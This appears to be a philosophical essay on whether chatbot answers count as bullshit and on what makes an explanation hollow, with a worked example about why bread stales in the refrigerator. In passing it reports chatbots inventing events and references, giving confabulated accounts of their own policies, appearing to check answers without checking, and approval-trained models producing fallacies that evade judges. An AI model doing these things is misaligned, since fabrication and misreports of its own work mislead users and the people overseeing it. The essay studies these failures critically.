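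Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied the related idea of role play to language models in a 2023 article in Nature. Playing a role can involve real thinking. A commenter on a 2025 forum post about model-written text recalled a live-action role-playing game in which the players, in character, solved a logic puzzle, worked out the rules of a magic system and cast powerful spells. Those players had minds of their own and could break character when it seemed right, but comparing a chatbot to a character leaves open whether anything behind it corresponds to a player. The comparison also fits some uses of chatbots better than others. *Chatbot apologies* points out that the company behind Replika advertises it as "the AI companion who cares", which invites users to take the character for a real companion.

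### Between assertion and noise

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that Mallory's account treats chatbots like calculators, even though chatbots do much more of what people do when they assert something. They defend a claim when a user challenges it, give reasons for it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. They also switch between different uses of language, which is why a falsehood worries us in an answer but not in a short story. And if developers have trained a model to be accurate, its output is arguably meant in part to inform.

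Against this, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that only something subject to sanctions from others can make assertions. Its listeners must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because people notice how reliable they are and RLHF adjusts them in response to ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. It also meets the first two conditions, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything.

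The speaker might instead be a person or organisation behind the system. Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, where she speaks but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne reply that an ordinary chatbot has no clear counterpart to the father. A police department that has a program issue traffic fines might qualify, if it endorses in advance whatever the program writes. But nobody at a chatbot company decided to tell the shopkeeper about market conditions. This also counts against the idea of bullshit by proxy.

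Williams and Bayne's own proposal compares chatbots to small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today may answer "zoo!" with only a vague idea of what a zoo is, and little grasp of what her listener already knows or of the rules about telling the truth. It would be odd to call her answer a full assertion or to treat it as a meaningless sound like the wind. Williams and Bayne call it proto-assertion and think that chatbots do something comparable, though with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot probably has a firmer grasp of many words than a toddler, and some experiments have found internal states in language models that behave a little like beliefs.

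Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, since a person has either made a promise or not. That is plausible for promises between adults, but if it held for all speech acts, every child would start making assertions at some definite moment. It seems better to say that assertion comes in degrees, and this weakens the objection that a model cannot lie or bullshit because it does not speak. If a model partly asserts things, it may also partly meet the conditions for bullshit, to an extent that depends on facts about the model.

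Williams and Bayne recognize that the evidence from behaviour calls for some caution. A fluent defence of a claim may just be more plausible text, like the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

### Bullshit without a mind

Fisher raises the objection about wind and stones in order to get around it. She thinks that the critics of ChatGPT are broadly right, but that they rely on a definition written for beings with minds. She therefore looks for something in a program that could take the place of a speaker's attitude to truth, and chooses a procedure for checking. On her definition, a system is engaged in "mindless bullshitting" if:

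- someone has given it a prompt that seeks facts;
- it responds with propositional content, meaning something that can be true or false;
- it has not first assessed that content for truth or falsity.

The definition mentions no speaker, belief or intention. It excludes the wind, which does not respond to questions, and any story that a user has asked for. It covers any factual answer that a model produces simply by adding one likely word after another, which Fisher took to be how models work by default.

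In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that Major had been shaking hands at a local event or garden party in the summer of 1992 when he stepped too close to the edge, that photographers captured the scene, and that he emerged soaked but smiling. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident and that she might be misremembering.

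It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it apparently had not, because other users had still obtained false accounts from the same or similar prompts. A model might produce a denial without checking anything, perhaps because later training had made denials a likely response to odd questions about politicians. The November answer was better than the October one, but by Fisher's definition it may also have been bullshit, and a reader could not have told from the text whether it was.

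Fisher uses the example only to show what is possible. A developer could have a program compare each draft with existing sources before the user sees it, or have the model look up a fact instead of generating one. She concludes that language models can bullshit but need not. A checked answer can be false, or rest on poor sources, and still not be bullshit, just as a person who sincerely repeats a false belief is not bullshitting. She also imagines a model that checks its drafts and releases only the false ones, which would be doing something like lying rather than bullshitting.

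Chatbots now often search the web and review their own work before they answer. Fisher's definition still applies to them, and by that definition they bullshit less than they did in 2023. But applying it now depends heavily on what counts as assessing a claim. Suppose a model finds three web pages and summarizes them. Fisher had in mind a program that retrieves a proposition and passes it on, but a summary is new text and can go beyond its sources. Or suppose a model drafts an answer, writes that it will check the draft, and then approves it without comparing it with anything. If this counts as assessment, a model can avoid bullshitting, by Fisher's definition, merely by appearing to check.

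Fisher's own discussion contains a stricter test, since she asks whether information that would confirm or refute the content constrains the model's output. On this reading, a search counts only if a contrary result would have changed the answer. This resembles Stokke and Fallis's proposed test for whether a person is guided by the truth.

Her example of calculation raises a different problem. She says that ChatGPT stops bullshitting when it hands a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes the distance from their coordinates. The result is trustworthy because the method is reliable, whether or not anything assesses the result afterwards. If a reliable method is enough, then a language model trained to multiply reliably should not count as bullshitting when it multiplies, even if it checks nothing at the time. It might be better to say that a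 system bullshits when neither its training nor anything it does while answering makes its answer depend on what is true. By that definition, a model would bullshit on some subjects and not on others.

However, no version of the definition covers the shopkeeper's sentence. Any book on retailing would confirm that sales depend on customer preferences, market conditions and internal factors. A model could check this carefully and still send it to her.

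### The standing to apologize

For some kinds of text, checking the facts would not help much. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe telling Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that one of its answers had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this could be, and wanted to help make things right. They argue that Copilot lacked the standing to apologize. An umpire can put a player out by calling him out, but a spectator who shouts the same word has no effect on the game, even if he is right. Apologizing is also an act that requires standing, and only someone who can take responsibility for the wrong has it.

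They compare the chatbot's apology with the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal, in which the person apologizing accepts blame, feels regret and commits to not repeating the wrong. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next cannot make that commitment. Chatbots also tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

Mallory's make-believe doesn't help with apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry only adds to the story about the chatbot, whereas pretending that it has stated a fact can lead the user to that fact. Magnus and colleagues allow that the pretence could carry some information if chatbots apologized more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologize when they had made none. They also reject Cohen's output-based account, because the same words could be a sincere apology if a person said them.

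Most explanations require no such standing. A correct account of why a bridge collapsed is useful whoever gives it. But an explanation of one's own conduct is more like an apology, as another of their examples shows. A user asked a chatbot on the search engine DuckDuckGo for links to its sources, then asked why it could not give any. It replied that links might breach copyright or look like endorsements. When the user said this made no sense, it replied that its training data contained no links and that it had been instructed not to give direct ones. It added that it had no insight into the reasons for this policy and should not have made the claims about copyright. The first reply had the form of an explanation, but by the chatbot's own later account it was given without access to the real reasons, and that account may be no better founded.

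### A thinker to question

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the forum post that prompted the comment about role-playing, TsviBT (2025) extends the demand for somebody behind the words to nearly all public writing. If two people think in quite different ways but publish identical texts, TsviBT argues, the difference still matters to readers who have only the text, because they have to take most statements on trust. They want to know how the author came to believe a statement, to be able to ask for an example, and to be able to trust the author less next time if the statement turns out to be wrong.

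They may also need to trace a claim to its source. If Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that Alice is a cheat, David has two witnesses against her, unless both are relying on Eve. TsviBT thinks this kind of inquiry is impossible with a model's text, because the sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

Part of this argument is now less convincing. TsviBT wrote that no mind behind the text would correct itself, run experiments or gain relevant new information. A commenter replied that GPT-5 already wrote code, corrected itself and looked things up when the task was hard enough, though it learned nothing lasting from the exchange. TsviBT answered that the claim was about investigations that end in interesting new concepts. The main argument doesn't depend on this claim. Even if models turned out to have minds, TsviBT says, their text would not be the testimony of the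 person who posts it. Another commenter observed that nearly the same is true of a human ghostwriter's text. The point about testimony is a good reason not to pass off a model's writing as one's own, which some forums now forbid, but it doesn't apply to the shopkeeper, who knew that she was reading a chatbot's text.

A third commenter tested TsviBT's argument by comparing two hypothetical posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that is easy to verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The other contains accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If a model generated both posts, the number is as valuable as before, but the interviews are worthless. TsviBT's argument therefore holds only for text that readers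 must take on trust because they cannot check it themselves.

Explanations fall somewhere in between, depending on their content. If the shopkeeper had read that a cheaper rival had opened round the corner in April, she could have gone to look and compared the date with her takings. "A complex interplay" gives her nothing to check. If the consultant had written it, the shopkeeper could have asked which preferences she meant, and after a week in the shop the consultant might well have known. The chatbot will answer the same question, but it has never been to the shop, and she would have to check that answer too.

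## The view that bullshit is a fault of the text

Looking for bullshit in the text itself avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot has a state of mind. G. A. Cohen took this approach in "Deeper into Bullshit" (2002), which dealt with academic philosophy and social theory, some of it by people he believed to be honest. He advised critics to attack the product rather than the process behind it, because they can see only the product.

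### Text that nobody can make clear

The Oxford English Dictionary gives the noun "bullshit" two meanings: nonsense or rubbish, and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt had written about insincere talk, while Cohen was interested in nonsense, particularly what he called "unclarifiable unclarity". Such a text is obscure, and any attempt to clarify it produces something that nobody would recognize as a version of the original. This explains why people who defend the philosopher Hegel against the charge of bullshit try to show that what he wrote makes sense, rather than that he cared about the truth.

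Cohen declines to define "clear", but he describes several ways a text can be unclear. A sentence may be obscure in itself. It may also be plain while its point is obscure, as some readers find with Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion if it could speak. Or it may be unclear why one statement should make another more credible. This matters especially for explanations, because their sentences can all be plain while the connection between them is missing.

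He also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur Brown, of whether adding or removing a "not" makes the text more or less plausible. If it makes no difference to a reader, that reader has not grasped any claim in the text. Cohen thinks the test would catch the physicist Alan Sokal's parody of postmodern theory, which the journal Social Text published in 1996 as a serious article. His favourite example of bullshit is a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who describes dialectic as a form of explanation "specifically adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle" in history. Most readers would probably accept "not specifically adapted" just as readily. Cohen adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

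Cohen points out that a text can pass the test and still be bullshit. Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, say that one can at least be sure that a text that fails is bullshit, but this goes slightly too far. "There was an even number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square at noon yesterday" fails because it is exactly as plausible as its denial, yet it is perfectly clear. The test works better if one asks whether the reader can say what would be different if the denial were true, which anyone can do for the pigeons but hardly anyone can do for Balibar's dialectic.

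The shopkeeper's sentence passes easily because nobody would believe that her sales do not reflect customer preferences, market conditions or internal factors. The sentence is clear and true, but she did not need to hear it because its denial is absurd.

Cohen allows that other faults can make a text bullshit too, such as arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or evidence, and comments that are hopelessly speculative. His example of a speculative comment is that sex occupies people's thoughts far more today than it did a century ago. The claim is clear and could be true, but nobody could find out whether it is. Maes and Schaubroeck argue that Frankfurt and Cohen still leave out at least one kind of bullshit. They begin with popular books on astrology, numerology and the hidden messages in water crystals. Someone may write such a book sincerely and quite clearly, so Cohen would have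 to class it as bullshit for its poor arguments.

Poetry causes him more difficulty, because a good poem may also be impossible to clarify. He could exempt anything that its author offers as a poem, but then whether the same words were bullshit would depend on the author's intention, which he wanted to avoid. So he adds that an unclarifiable text is bullshit only if it is also not suggestive, meaning that it does not stimulate worthwhile thought. The definition still does not depend on the author's intention, but it now depends on the reader, since a text may stimulate one person and not another.

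Some people produce bullshit deliberately, to impress or to prop up a weak claim, but others do so unintentionally. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested to Cohen how this second kind can happen. An academic who wants to be profound can see that he has failed when he writes clearly. When he writes unclearly, nobody can show that the result isn't profound, so he can go on thinking that it is. He therefore keeps obscure sentences when he edits, without ever having set out to be obscure. Training on human ratings could have a similar effect if raters mark down answers whose weaknesses they can see but don't mark down vaguer ones.

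### Frankfurt's reply

Cohen called the kind of bullshit Frankfurt studied "one flower in the lush garden of bullshit". Frankfurt replied that he did not doubt this, joking that he hesitated to endorse it only because bullshit is an animal product, not a plant. Inside Higher Ed's *A Critique of Pure BS* criticized the publisher of Frankfurt's book for not directing readers to Cohen's essay. The 2025 anniversary edition remedies this by printing Frankfurt's reply as a postscript.

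According to the Dublin Review of Books' *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026), Frankfurt thought Cohen's kind of bullshit much less important and dangerous than the kind he had described himself, because few people read unintelligible texts and what happens in universities may have little influence elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for French Marxism, but it would be harder to apply to the faults of chatbots' answers, which a great many people read and which are usually easy to follow.

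Frankfurt also objected to the definition, according to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025). He thought that Cohen, of all people, could not leave "clear" undefined. He asked how much of a text must be unclear before the whole counts as bullshit, and how anyone could know that a text is unclear by nature, when difficult and original work often looks absurd until scholars have explained it. This last objection is serious, because calling a text unclarifiable means predicting that nobody will ever clarify it. It matters less for everyday explanations, because a reader such as a shopkeeper ordering autumn stock has to act soon and can't wait years for someone to clarify the text.

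### Faults in a model's output

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan brought this approach to language models in 2025, in a reply to Hicks and colleagues. Wyatt reports that both sides agree that models produce bullshit at least some of the time. But developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth. It is misleading to call such a model wholly indifferent to truth, and if it isn't indifferent, indifference can't be what makes some of its answers bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan therefore look for the reason in the answers themselves, and list "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity" as faults that a model may produce even after such training.

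The faults on this list need different kinds of checking. A reader usually needs another source to find out that an answer is false, but she can often tell that it is shallow by asking what she has learned from it. Pseudo-profundity is harder to spot, and psychologists have run experiments on who falls for it.

Gunkel and Coghlan see two further advantages in judging the output. Critics no longer have to compare the model with a person who could have cared about the truth, and they can call some of its answers bullshit without condemning them all. Wyatt illustrates the second advantage with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth. It gives him five, but a Google search shows that none of them exists. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft article as a hard-headed referee for the journal Mind would. The report identifies significant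 flaws he had missed, which helps him improve the article. It would be natural to call the references bullshit but strange to call the report bullshit, yet Hicks and colleagues have to apply the word to both.

This is a good reason to reject their definition but, as Wyatt admits, not every process-based account. Fisher's account is selective too, since a model that checks a claim first is not bullshitting by her definition. But she would sort Wyatt's cases by whether Claude assessed its criticisms before writing them down. If it didn't, the report would be bullshit however much it helped him. Wyatt's reaction depends on how useful the report was, and he could react the same way without knowing how Claude wrote it. Routledge, who wants memorable names for particular kinds of faulty output, is close to Gunkel and Coghlan here, although he would not call any of those faults bullshit.

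Gunkel and Coghlan also defend "hallucination" and "confabulation" as metaphors. Hicks and colleagues had objected, in Scientific American and elsewhere, that ChatGPT has no eyesight that could go wrong as Macbeth's does. This is a strong objection to using "hallucination" literally, but a metaphor only has to fit in the respects for which people use it. The name "computer virus" rightly suggests something that copies itself and spreads between machines, even though the program is not alive. "Confabulation" fits fairly well by this standard. Like a confabulating patient's story, an invented reference fluently fills a gap, and no one need have intended to deceive.

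Pantsar and Fabry objected that such metaphors don't explain why a mistake happened, but a name for a fault doesn't have to explain it. However, both words apply only to content that is false or unsupported, so anyone listing the faults of chatbots' answers would need another word for shallowness.

### Sardines in oil

The philosopher Florian Cova gives the most detailed output-based account of bullshit in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024). One of his introductory examples is a French cartoon in which a man in a restaurant orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and the waiter brings him sardines in oil.

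The dish has a bullshit name, but the person who chose it was not indifferent to the truth. He picked the name to suit the food and would never have given it to a plate of venison. Experienced diners could even work out roughly what to expect. Cova finds the same mix of bullshit and concern for the truth in inflated CVs. A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet writes that she was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. She makes sure this is true in some sense, because she doesn't want to be caught in a lie.

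A defender of Frankfurt might say that the student cares about truth only as a means to an end. Cova replies that this would count far too many people as bullshitters. Someone who gives correct answers in an exam only to get a good mark is not bullshitting. Nor is a scientist who tests his theories scrupulously because he wants a Nobel Prize and knows that he won't get one for a wrong theory.

According to Cova, a claim is bullshit if two things are true of it:

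1. Someone presents it as an interesting contribution to a certain inquiry, or it appears to be one at first sight.
2. If a minimally competent inquirer inspected it more closely, it would turn out to contribute something much less interesting.

Roughly, a contribution is interesting if it answers a question that matters to the people asking, in a surprising or illuminating way. It may give them new information or help them fit what they already knew into a coherent explanation. This condition excludes modest claims, including modest lies. A cheating husband who says he had lunch with Bob from Accounting is lying, but his lie is too dull to be bullshit. If he said he had lunch with Barack Obama, his claim would be both a lie and bullshit.

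In a closer inspection, the inquirer first asks what the claim really means, then looks up easily available information to see whether the claim is trivial and whether it is true or at least reasonably supported. She need not be a specialist, but she understands the terms and the basics of any theory involved, recognizes obviously bad arguments, and knows what most people around her know. Cova sets the standard this low so that some failed ideas, such as a bold hypothesis that takes a colleague years of work to disprove, don't count as bullshit.

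A claim can meet the second condition by turning out to be meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence, or irrelevant. Cohen's unclarifiable texts belong with the meaningless claims. Cova illustrates irrelevance with an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A politician who opposes abortion is asked whether she would appoint judges who support Roe v. Wade, the decision that protected abortion rights in the United States. She replies that there are many things to consider, that the Supreme Court is a venerable institution, and that she wants judges with outstanding minds. Her reply does not answer the question, though she may believe all of it.

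The diner reads the menu to learn what he is going to eat, and the name makes the dish seem rare. When he asks what a prince of the seas might be, and which fruit of Provence goes into a sauce, he finds only a fish and some oil. The name was accurate in a way, but the dish no longer seems special once he works out what it means.

Cova has another argument for judging the claim itself. John trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. Suppose he hears in one that homeopathy can cure cancer or, in a parallel case, that it doesn't work. He takes equal care over the evidence in both cases, but only the first claim seems to be bullshit. Cova aims this argument at philosophers who define bullshit by careless inquiry. It also counts somewhat against Hicks and colleagues' argument that ChatGPT's true and false statements are both bullshit because it produces them in the same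 way. They could reply that John, unlike ChatGPT, cares about the truth.

Cova also uses his definition to explain how bullshit spreads among people who do care about the truth. Professors who despise exaggeration still write extravagant letters of reference, because a plain letter would put their student at a disadvantage when others have extravagant ones. He expects bullshit wherever success depends on making a good impression with words. Training language models on human ratings fits this description rather well.

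The definition also covers the answer the chatbot gave the shopkeeper, which none of the process-based accounts singled out. Her question mattered to her, the chatbot's sentence was presented as an answer, and a moment's thought showed that it was trivial. A hollow explanation might therefore be just one kind of Cova's bullshit, unless it has a fault beyond triviality and the others in his definition.

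### Wyatt's shorter definition

Wyatt finds Cova's account plausible but thinks it is more complicated than it needs to be. In his own version, which leaves out interest and the competent inquirer, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The five invented articles did not help him find real ones, whereas the referee's report helped him improve his draft. Wyatt also lists features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, such as being trivial, vague, misleading, inaccurate or completely fabricated.

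The sardine example is a problem for Wyatt's definition. In his version of the story, Shane, a New Zealander in Nice, points at a dish on a menu he can't read. The waiter translates its grand name into English, and Shane orders it and is disappointed. Wyatt says that the waiter's statement furthered none of Shane's aims. But one of those aims was to find out whether he would like the dish, and he could at least learn from "Prince of the Seas" that it comes from the sea. If he hated fish, that would have been very useful to know. Cova had chosen the example because the name carries such information. His definition can allow for this, since bullshit only has to be much less interesting than it seemed. Under Wyatt's definition, one useful piece of information is enough to stop an assertion from counting as bullshit. He could avoid this by asking whether an assertion helps on balance, but his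 definition would then be less simple.

Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a railway clerk, reading from a timetable that changed overnight, sends a traveller to platform 4, and she misses her train because it leaves from platform 9. The clerk's answer furthered none of her aims, so it was bullshit by Wyatt's definition, which seems unfair to the clerk. Some mistakes do help. A clerk who says that a train leaves at 10:15 when it leaves at 10:17 has still helped, and a scientist's false hypothesis may help by ruling something out. But a wrong answer to a simple question usually helps nobody.

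One of Wyatt's own examples suggests that he would accept this. He imagines a language model whose developers trained it only on recent medical articles and taught it to answer every question directly. Someone asks it when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born, and the model has no information about her. Wyatt says that it is disposed to produce bullshit in this context, and it does seem right to call its answer bullshit. Now imagine a second model that was trained on a good deal of American history, including a book with a misprint, and gives the same wrong year. Wyatt's definition has to treat the two answers alike, since they are equally useless, but the second looks much more like an honest error. If "bullshit" seems to suit only the first answer, that is because of how it was produced, by a model answering without any relevant information.

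Wyatt could reply, as Cohen would, that calling an answer bullshit does not accuse anyone of bullshitting. That would clear the clerk, but it would also leave "bullshit" meaning little more than "useless answer", and people who complain of bullshit normally mean something worse. Cova does somewhat better here. A platform number is about as interesting as lunch with Bob, so the clerk's mistake arguably never seemed interesting. But it was new information about something that mattered to the traveller, and a glance at the departure board would have shown that it was false. Whether the clerk's answer is bullshit on Cova's view depends on how surprising or illuminating a claim has to be.

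Cova and Wyatt also disagree about what bullshitting is. Cova holds that people bullshit when they care more about the general impression they make than about their particular claims, and know they have no good reason to think that impression is justified. Wyatt won't apply this definition to language models because it would imply that they communicate, have concerns and are aware of things. He proposes that anything running a process that produces bullshit more often than not is bullshitting while it does so.

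This avoids mental terms, but the result depends on how one describes the process. When a chatbot gives a stranger's birthday, it is both answering a question, which it may usually do well, and answering a question about a date that appears once in its training data, which it may usually do badly. Wyatt is more cautious about whether models are bullshitters. He says that they are in some contexts and not in others, and in his examples the answer depends on whether the model has access to the relevant information.

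### Whose inspection?

Although Cova locates bullshit in the text, he says that the same claim can be bullshit in one society and not in another, because what is interesting depends on how people respond. The claim that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system would be bullshit in Europe today, but it was not in the fifteenth century. The philosopher Victor Moberger sees this variation as a reason to prefer a process-based account. Cova answers that the example shows only that the social setting matters, not that the speaker's intentions do.

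The competence that an inquirer needs also varies. Cova quotes two sentences about thermodynamics from a psychological test, one scientifically valid and the other nonsense, and admits that he could not tell which was which. The nonsense is still bullshit by his definition, because someone with a basic grasp of the physics could tell the two apart. So a reader can be mistaken about whether a text is bullshit. Cohen said much the same about clarity, that people apply different standards and some of them may be wrong.

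But Cova's definition also refers to how a claim appears at first sight, and he says less about whose first sight he means. A beginner learns something from the claim that the total entropy of interacting systems increases in a natural process, while a physicist finds it tedious. This dependence on the reader seems acceptable and even desirable for explanations, because what explains something to a person depends partly on what she already knows. One should judge an answer to a shopkeeper by what a shopkeeper could learn from it.

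A more awkward problem is that Cova's definition depends on how easily people can check things. Today anyone can discover in a minute that five articles do not exist. In 1980 this could have taken several trips to a library, so the same list might not have counted as bullshit. A similar problem could arise as models improve. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval produced subtle fallacies that judges with three minutes often missed. If a model's mistakes became so subtle that only a specialist with a week could find them, Cova would have to class them with the bold hypothesis that took years to disprove. By his definition, the model's answers would then contain less bullshit, even if just as many of them were wrong.

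## The view that hollow explanation is a kind of its own

Definitions of bullshit have to cover menus and campaign speeches as well as answers to questions. The shopkeeper had asked for something more specific, an explanation. A text can be true, clear and sincere and still fail to explain, and identifying when this happens requires an account of what an explanation contains.

### What an explanation needs

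Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds his account on a physics problem. A long, straight wire carries an even electric charge, and a student wants to know why the field around it is as strong as it is. The textbook treats the wire as a row of tiny charges, adds up what each contributes, and arrives at

E = λ ÷ (2πε₀r)

where E is the strength of the field, λ the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. Many philosophers used to say that this explains the field because it derives the field from a law, so that the student could have expected it. Woodward points to something else the student can do with the derivation, which is to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Twice the charge would give twice the field, and at twice the distance the field would be half as strong. The same method gives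 the field of a wire that someone has bent into a circle. The student also learns what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

Woodward holds that answering a range of these "what if things had been different" questions is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something. By this standard, the pills explain nothing in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One could have predicted the outcome, since no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but it would have been the same without them. Barometers are a harder case. Storms often follow a falling barometer, and in a sense it is true that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen if somebody intervened on the barometer alone. Turning the needle by hand does not prevent a storm,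 so the reading does not explain the storm. The storm is explained by the fall in air pressure, which also causes the barometer to fall.

The link between factor and outcome must also hold under such interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but putting a penny in the pocket will not turn it into a dime. Giving a plant more water does change its height. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that explanatory generalizations show what an outcome depends on in this way.

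A text that lets its reader answer what-if questions needs at least four components, and a reader who has to decide whether to believe it needs a fifth:

- A definite question: an outcome, and the alternatives that might have happened instead.
- A named factor: something that could have been otherwise and on which the outcome depends.
- A link from factor to outcome: how, or by what rule, a change in one changes the other.
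- What would otherwise differ: at least one case in which the factor is different, and what happens then.
- Support: evidence for the link, or a way for the reader to get some.

Woodward does not give this list himself. He would presumably say that the explanation is the account of what would have been different under other conditions, and that people need the other components to state it or trust it. Support belongs on the list because a person can answer as many what-if questions with a false story as with a true one. Woodward limits his paper to causal explanations of general facts, whereas the shopkeeper had asked about a single event. He believes his account extends to single events, and for everyday purposes it seems to. If her customers left because a cheaper rival had opened, most of them would have stayed had it not opened.

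### Five answers about stale bread

Bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the kitchen counter. This surprises many people, and food scientists can explain it fairly well, so asking why it happens is a convenient way to compare different sorts of answer. The five answers below, and the people who give them, are invented.

- Full explanation. A food scientist says: "Baking breaks up the crystals in the starch. Afterwards they slowly form again, which makes the crumb firm. They form faster just above freezing than at room temperature, so the refrigerator speeds up staling. In the freezer it is far slower. Put some slices in each, in sealed bags, and compare them after three days."
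- Lie. A refrigerator salesman who knows all this says: "Only old refrigerators do that. The coolant leaks and hardens the crumb. We tested fifty loaves in our new model and they stayed soft."
- Bullshit. A guest on a cookery programme, who has never thought about the question and wants to sound like an expert, says: "It's the vibration from the motor. It shakes the air out of the crumb."
- Honest error. A neighbour says: "The refrigerator dries it out. Mine was like a biscuit after two days. Seal it in a bag and it will keep as well as on the counter."
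- Hollow answer. A chatbot writes: "Cold affects the bread's internal structure, which changes its texture and how long it stays fresh."

Research supports the scientist. As bread cools, its starch molecules begin to return to the crystalline order they had before baking (IUFoST, *The Complexities of Bread Staling*, 2017). Aguirre, Osella and colleagues stored bread at 25, 4 and −18 °C and found that the starch recrystallized fastest at 4 °C (*Effect of storage temperature on starch retrogradation of bread staling*, 2011). At −18 °C existing crystals could still grow, but no new ones formed. The food scientist Marina Corrado kept rolls in sealed plastic bags for up to three days, and they also went stale fastest in the refrigerator, while the freezer slowed staling without stopping it (Quadram Institute, *What is the best way to store bread?*, 2022).

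The scientist has simplified a little. According to *The Mechanism Underlying the Increase in Bread Hardness*, recrystallizing starch is only one of several things that make bread firm at room temperature. This complicates the explanation for bread kept on the counter, but that bread still differs from bread kept in the refrigerator.

The neighbour's answer is wrong, but it implies a test. If drying were the reason, a sealed bag should remove the difference. Alpers, Kerpes and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread*, in effect ran this test with loaves from a bakery in Freising. Over ten days in plastic bags, wheat bread lost about 3% of its moisture at both 22 °C and 8 °C, but it firmed by 0.41 newtons a day in the cold and only 0.29 at room temperature. Drying does matter in other conditions. A loaf in a perforated paper bag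 at room temperature lost 10% of its moisture and firmed faster than the one in the refrigerator. The neighbour had therefore named a real cause of stale bread, but not the one that makes the refrigerator worse than the counter.

No experiment could correct the chatbot in this way, because what it wrote is true. Cold does affect the structure of bread, and this changes its texture and how long it stays fresh. But suppose the reader is going on holiday and wonders whether to freeze the loaf. She might guess that a freezer would be worse still because it is colder than a refrigerator, or she might guess the opposite. The chatbot's sentence gives her no reason to prefer either guess, while the scientist's answer settles the matter. Alpers and colleagues also report that starch in bread recrystallizes only between about −5 and 60 °C, and a household freezer is well below that, so the effect should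 reverse.

The same sentence could be written about cheese, since cold also affects the internal structure of cheese, which changes its texture and how long it stays fresh. But cheese keeps better in the refrigerator, so the same words would accompany the opposite outcome. The scientist's answer can't be reused this way because it depends on starch, and cheese has almost no starch.

| Answer | Does the speaker believe it? | Concern for truth | Is it true? | Components present |
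|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Lie | No, believes it false | Keeps track of the truth in order to hide it | No | Question, factor, link and what would differ; the support is invented |
| Bullshit | Has no opinion | None | No, though it could have been by luck | Question, factor and link; what would differ only by implication |
| Honest error | Yes | Yes | No | All five, but the support is too weak |
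| Hollow answer | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Yes | Only the question and the factor it already named, cold |

Knowing whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it and whether the speaker is concerned for the truth is enough to tell lies, bullshit and honest errors apart, but not to identify a hollow explanation. The neighbour could have said the chatbot's sentence sincerely. The guest on the cookery programme could have said it to fill the silence, and it would then have been both bullshit and a hollow explanation. So if hollow explanation is a kind of its own, this can only mean that it has its own defining fault, and a hollow explanation can still be something else as well.

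The table also separates being hollow from being false. Someone who believes the neighbour's explanation will buy plastic bags and still eat stale bread, so in the short run she is worse off than someone who read the chatbot's sentence. But she can discover that the neighbour was wrong, because the bread will go stale even in a sealed bag.

### Cargo cults and fake explanations

The idea that something can have every outward feature of an explanation and still lack the essential part is much older than chatbots. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a Caltech commencement address, Feynman (1974) described South Sea islanders who had seen aeroplanes land with goods during the war and wanted them to return. They built runways, lit fires beside them, and put a man in a wooden hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed. He thought much research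 on education and psychology was similar.

He found that a kind of honesty was missing, one that goes well beyond not lying. Researchers should report whatever might make their result wrong, including other causes that could produce it and how they ruled those causes out. A theory should also get something right besides the facts that suggested it. These requirements closely match support and an account of what would otherwise differ.

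One of Feynman's examples resembles the chatbot's sentence about bread. An advertisement had said that Wesson Oil does not soak through food. This was true, but Feynman pointed out that at one temperature no oil soaks through food, and at another every oil does, including Wesson. In Woodward's terms, the brand makes no difference, like the copper in the wire. The advertisement names the brand but leaves out temperature, which does make a difference. Unlike the sentence about bread, which leads its reader to believe hardly anything, the advertisement leads people to believe something false about other oils.

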